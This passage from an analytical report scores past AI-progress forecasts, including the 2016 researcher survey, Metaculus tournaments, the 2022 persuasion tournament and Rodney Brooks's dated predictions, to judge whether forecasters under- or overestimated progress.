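Rounding can also make a fair record look lopsided. If a task had a 10% chance of arriving by year 3 and 50% by year 10, Levermore's calibration chart rounded its chance at year 5.5 down to 10%. A straight line between the two points gives about 24%. For ten such tasks, rounding down cuts the expected number of arrivals by year 5.5 from more than two to one, so a fair forecast looks as if it predicted arrivals too late.

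Some forecasts fail for reasons that have little to do with AI's abilities. Dillon found questions on which performance had barely improved, apparently because nobody had tried the task. In another case, a system met the technical requirements, but the question also required someone to submit the result to a journal. Both cases look like slow progress. A lab may also achieve something without publishing it, so the public record can lag behind what AI can already do.

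Overdue questions may never be resolved, which leaves them out of the record. The person who wrote many of Metaculus's AI questions told Dillon that up to 40 overdue ones would be resolved within weeks, but eighteen months later that had not happened. The neglected questions seem likely to be mostly about things that didn't occur, because an arrival is easier to notice. If so, the remaining record will make forecasters appear to have underestimated the pace of progress more than they did.

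### Rules for a fair tally

1. Choose the forecasts before checking the outcomes, and use every forecast from each source, including answers of "not by then".
2. Work from what the forecaster wrote at the time, not from anyone's memory of it.
3. Decide in advance whether a demonstration, feasibility or deployment counts. Have someone without a stake judge the outcomes, and report the total with the unclear cases counted both ways.
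4. Pick one scoring date. For forecasts with ranges, add up the probabilities they gave for that date and compare the sum with the number of arrivals.
5. Leave out yes-or-no questions whose deadlines have not passed, even if the event has already happened.
6. Keep overdue forecasts in the count, and mark the ones that nobody seems to have attempted.
7. Report short-range and long-range forecasts separately, and keep promises without a probability apart from both.
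8. Treat milestones that depend on the same advance as close to one piece of evidence.

Few collections of AI forecasts are large enough to show whether the forecasts were fair once some questions are excluded and others remain unanswered. Dillon started with 259 questions and analysed 98, of which 34 were date questions that still had no answer.

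## When whole sets of forecasts are scored, which way do the errors lean?

The fairest evidence comes from sets of forecasts fixed in advance and then scored in full. In the few that exist for AI, forecasters mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests and how much money AI companies would make. They often overestimated progress that depended on robots, computing hardware or other physical technology. The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers covers both kinds of progress, and its errors are close to balanced.

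### How the 2016 survey scored in 2023

In February 2023 Levermore judged that AI had achieved ten of the survey's 32 tasks, while the researchers' median answers implied about nine. Those answers had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time and about 0.36 for picking 10%, 50% or 90% at random.

To test whether the errors leaned one way, Levermore recalculated the score with the researchers' time estimates for the tasks either all lengthened or all shortened.

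| Change to the researchers' dates | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.26 |
| Every wait 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| No change | 0.21 |
| Every wait divided by 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Every wait divided by 1.5 | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random between tasks | 0.31 |

Shortening the predicted waits made the researchers' score worse, and so did lengthening them, which suggests that they did not generally expect progress to be too slow or too fast. The shuffled dates scored worst, which suggests that the researchers had some idea of which tasks AI would manage first. They were less good at this for some fields than others. Levermore found that AI had moved faster than they expected in writing text and code, and slower in playing games and in robotics.

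With only 32 tasks, a single verdict can change the score noticeably. Levermore counted the high school history essay as unmet and put the researchers' forecast for it at 10%. If AI could already write a good one, the squared error for that task would rise from 0.01 to 0.81, adding 0.025 to the average and bringing the score to about 0.24. Both of the 1.5-fold changes would then score 0.29, still worse than the original dates.

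Levermore's method also distorts the score. Besides rounding probabilities down, he counted only what labs had made public and used only the half of the answers that gave dates. He warns that accuracy over six years may be a poor guide to accuracy over several decades.

### Nine tasks that should nearly all be done

By mid-2026, nine of the tasks had passed the date by which the researchers gave AI a 90% chance of doing them. If their forecasts were well calibrated, AI should have failed at about one of the nine (9 × 10% = 0.9). The verdicts below use Grace and colleagues' published task descriptions. The latest verdict is from 2023 for every task except laundry.

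| Task | 90% date | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | Late 2021 | Judged met in 2023; AI beat leading professionals in 2019 | Yes |
| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | Mid-2022 | Humans unbeaten in 2017; judged unmet in 2023 | Unclear |
| Group pictures of unfamiliar kinds of object | Late 2022 | Judged met in 2023 | Yes |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | Mid-2026 | Judged met in 2023, though the method may not qualify | Probably |
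| Answer factual questions better than an expert, using the internet | Mid-2026 | Judged met in 2023 | Yes |
| Handle phone banking as well as human staff | Mid-2026 | Judged unmet in 2023 | Unclear |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time | Mid-2026 | In 2019 AI outranked 99.8% of players, but not the very best | Unclear |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | Mid-2026 | Judged unmet in 2023 | Unclear |
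| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Mid-2026 | Robots are still too slow | Probably not |

There were therefore between one and five failures. If each task independently had a 10% chance of failing, two or more failures would occur more than a fifth of the time, so two would be unremarkable. Three or more would occur about 5% of the time, and five or more about 0.1% of the time. How well the researchers did therefore depends almost entirely on how the four unclear tasks are counted.

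Angry Birds shows why these tasks are hard to judge. Players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks, and researchers have held an annual contest for AI players. *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (2018) explains that a program has to combine vision, planning and physical reasoning to solve levels it has never seen.

Humans were still undefeated that year, according to TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*. AI models have since become much better at the skills that *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* lists, but no leading lab seems to have made a serious attempt at the game, so the task may be feasible even though no one has shown that it is.

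The same is true of StarCraft and Atari, which leading labs largely stopped using as tests. A top lab could probably manage both games and phone banking now. If so, laundry is the only likely failure, and Angry Birds is a possible second because its date passed in 2022. One or two failures would be close to what fair forecasts would produce. None of the six tasks with mid-2026 dates can count as a late miss until mid-2027, because the survey's definition allows an extra year.

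### Two mathematical tasks at the other end

The clearest example of a milestone arriving earlier than forecast is the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American university students. The researchers gave AI a 10% chance of matching the best entrants by mid-2031 and a 50% chance by 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. The questions had been public for nearly a year, but AI has since solved much harder problems that nobody had solved before.

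The other task was to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, and to come up with the theorems as well. The researchers gave this a 10% chance by mid-2026 and a 50% chance by 2066. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes AI proving dozens of obscure theorems that summer, but calls it ambiguous whether AI could get a paper into a top journal. But OpenAI published its solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September, and by October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds more important open problems.

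However, people had posed those problems, and the survey's task requires AI to choose its own. If the results still count, AI completed the task about 40 years before the median date and within months of the 10% date, on the border between arriving earlier than the range and arriving inside it.

Fair forecasts for 32 tasks would eventually produce about three early misses, so one or two in mathematics are not surprising. Levermore does not give arrival dates for the ten tasks he judged met, so some of those may also have been early misses. The size of the errors is more striking than their number. AI mastered the Putnam in about a quarter of the median forecast time, while laundry folding has already taken nearly twice its median.

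A rough recount for the whole survey still looks fairly balanced. Drawing straight lines between each task's three stated points gives about 19 expected arrivals by December 2026. The ten from 2023, plus the essay, the Putnam, the theorems and the 5 km race, make 14. Current models can probably also translate as well as an untrained bilingual person, read aloud like an actor, recognise an object from one picture and imitate a particular singer, which would make 18. The other 14 tasks include laundry, LEGO and six kinds of game. Several of these are probably feasible too, so the researchers may have slightly underestimated progress.

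### Opposite errors on Metaculus

Metaculus ran a prize tournament on AI progress with 111 questions that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. The questions covered periods from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers.

Taken together, those answers showed no lean. If forecasters are unbiased, a tenth of the true values should fall below the 10% point of their distributions, half below the median and so on. The values in this tournament roughly fit that pattern.

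The errors balanced out because AI did better on benchmarks than forecasters expected, while measures of computing and counts of research papers grew more slowly. Economic measures also came in slightly below the forecasts, but chance could explain the difference.

Forecasters who expected too much growth were often far off. If forecasts are well calibrated, only a fifth of the results below the median should also fall below the 10th percentile. In this tournament, more than half did. This suggests that forecasters did not take the possibility of slow growth seriously enough.

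Some of those misses had little to do with AI. Pandemic supply disruptions and demand from cryptocurrency miners raised the price of graphics chips, which made forecasts of computing per dollar less accurate. Another question was about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of new papers in a six-month period can depend on conference deadlines. The benchmark errors are better evidence about AI, although most of the questions came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

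In an earlier Metaculus series, from late 2019 and early 2020, the errors did not lean in either direction across 34 answered questions. That sample is too small to check benchmarks and other subjects separately.

### Forecasting contests on benchmarks

The machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in 2021 in which professional forecasters predicted AI's benchmark scores. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that they underestimated progress, and did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023. The largest error was on MATH, a set of competition problems, where they expected AI to score about 13% by mid-2022 and it scored about 50%. In the first contest, however, they overestimated progress on a test of whether image recognition systems could resist deliberate tampering.

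The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered a wider range of subjects. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and climate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups gave low probabilities to what AI went on to achieve.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
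|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and one in 500 by the experts'. But better language models improve all four results at once. In the extreme case, where a single advance decided all four outcomes, the chance would be as high as the lowest of each group's probabilities, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters look too pessimistic under either assumption, while the experts' errors could be partly bad luck.

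The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. General caution about technology would not explain both kinds of error. Carbon capture plants, like robotaxi fleets, take years to finance and build, though government policy affects the plants more.

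Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favours such rules.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

The choice of forecasters may explain some of the underestimation. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey in which 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers, forecast at the start of 2025 where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

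| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
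| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

People who already expected fast progress made roughly accurate forecasts of test scores. They were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Five benchmarks are too few to show which way the errors lean, but these errors look very different from the superforecasters' in 2022.

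Even this group expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents reasoned that revenue would double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so a better starting point would have removed less than a quarter of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year.

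The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. Respondents gave probabilities of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, whereas the forecasts implied that one or two would. The forecasts' Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time would have scored, though three questions are too few to draw much from.

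### The newest panel is only partly scored

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Early results point towards underestimation. In spring 2026, panellists forecast the length of the longest software task AI would complete at 80% reliability by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

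Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, lists other forecasts that proved too low. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

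Panellists also disagreed widely, so some individual forecasts were better than the median. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts surveyed in 2025 gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test. Todd puts AI's score at 53% by the end of 2025.

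These results are not yet a full score, because most of the forecasts that will prove too high are still open. The panel has also answered questions about robotics, and the record on cars and household robots suggests that those forecasts are the most likely to prove too high.

### Why Brooks's dates can mostly fail in only one direction

Rodney Brooks's January 2018 predictions are the longest-running public set about machines in the physical world. They cover cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight, and he promised to review them every year until 2050. In January 2026 he concluded that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers had thought him very pessimistic in 2018.

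Most of Brooks's dates could never have shown that he was too optimistic. For example, he predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027, which is correct whether they get there in 2027, in 2060 or never. Electric cars made up less than 8.5% of sales in 2025, so Brooks considers the prediction safe but also calls it "probably wildly optimistic".

Of the 39 dates in the car and AI tables, 33 work this way, including four marked "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. The other six are "by" dates, several of them about what journalists and academics would be saying. The clearest failed "by" date is in the spaceflight table, where he predicted more than one suborbital tourist flight a week by 2026. He also says his 2031 date for a city closing a large area to human drivers is in grave danger.

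The set is therefore a better test of whether he was too pessimistic. If "no earlier than" meant a 10% chance that the event would happen before the given date, about three of the 33 events should eventually do so. Under the usual definition of driverless, one already has. He expected a driverless taxi service with free choice of destinations no earlier than 2032. A second event arguably came early too. He expected the first driverless taxi service in a major US city, even a very restricted one, no earlier than 2021, and Waymo opened to the public in October 2020, but in the suburbs of Phoenix. One or two early events out of 33 don't suggest that he was generally too pessimistic about physical technology.

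Brooks's grading is open to dispute because he sometimes changes the standard. He now accepts remote human help for the prediction about 50 cities but not for the 2032 one. If he accepted it for both, the 2032 prediction would be an error, while the one about 50 cities is not an error under either standard.

Brooks also graded himself generously on language models. He had predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would arrive no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He counts large language models, which became widely popular in 2023, but he also explains that they are built from deep neural networks, so on a strict reading the prediction has not yet come true. In his favour, he has kept the original wording public, so anyone can grade it again, and he admits that he was lucky with the date.

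One-year forecasts have the opposite limitation. State of AI Report's *Predictions* grades 59 forecasts that an annual review of the field published between 2018 and 2024, and counts 31 hits, eight partial hits and 20 misses. Most of the forecasts predicted an unusual event within 12 months, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. Such a forecast fails when the event does not happen in time, so the misses will mostly be events that the forecasters expected too soon.

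### The sets compared

| Set | Forecasters | What has been scored | Expected too little | Expected too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey | Machine learning researchers | 32 tasks | Mathematics, text, code | Laundry, some games |
| Metaculus tournament | Volunteers competing for prizes | 69 questions | Benchmarks | Computing, research papers |
| Steinhardt's contests | Professional forecasters | A few benchmarks | Mathematics, exam questions | Resistance to image tampering |
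| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters and experts | 38 questions, not all on AI | Benchmarks, the Mathematical Olympiad | Hydrogen, carbon capture |
| 2025 survey | Mostly junior AI professionals | 10 questions | Revenue, cybersecurity, computer use | Bug fixing, public concern |
| LEAP | Experts, superforecasters, the public | A few questions so far | Benchmarks, revenue | Too early to tell |
| Brooks | One roboticist | Dates up to 2028 | One or two taxi services | Space tourism |

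None of these sets is large enough to measure a modest lean. If forecasters were too low on 60% of questions and too high on 40%, it would take about 200 independent questions to reliably distinguish that from an even split, nearly three times as many as had resolved in the Metaculus tournament. The benchmark questions are also far from independent, because the same few language models set most of the records.

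There is even less evidence on the physical side. Of the three robot tasks in the 2016 survey, one was almost exactly on time, one is probably late and one is still within its range. The two climate technologies are not AI, and a temporary chip shortage caused some of the computing errors on Metaculus.

More evidence will come around 2030, when the next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament comes due. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. By mid-2031, the 90% date will also have passed for 18 of the 2016 survey's tasks, including building any LEGO set. That is twice as many as now.
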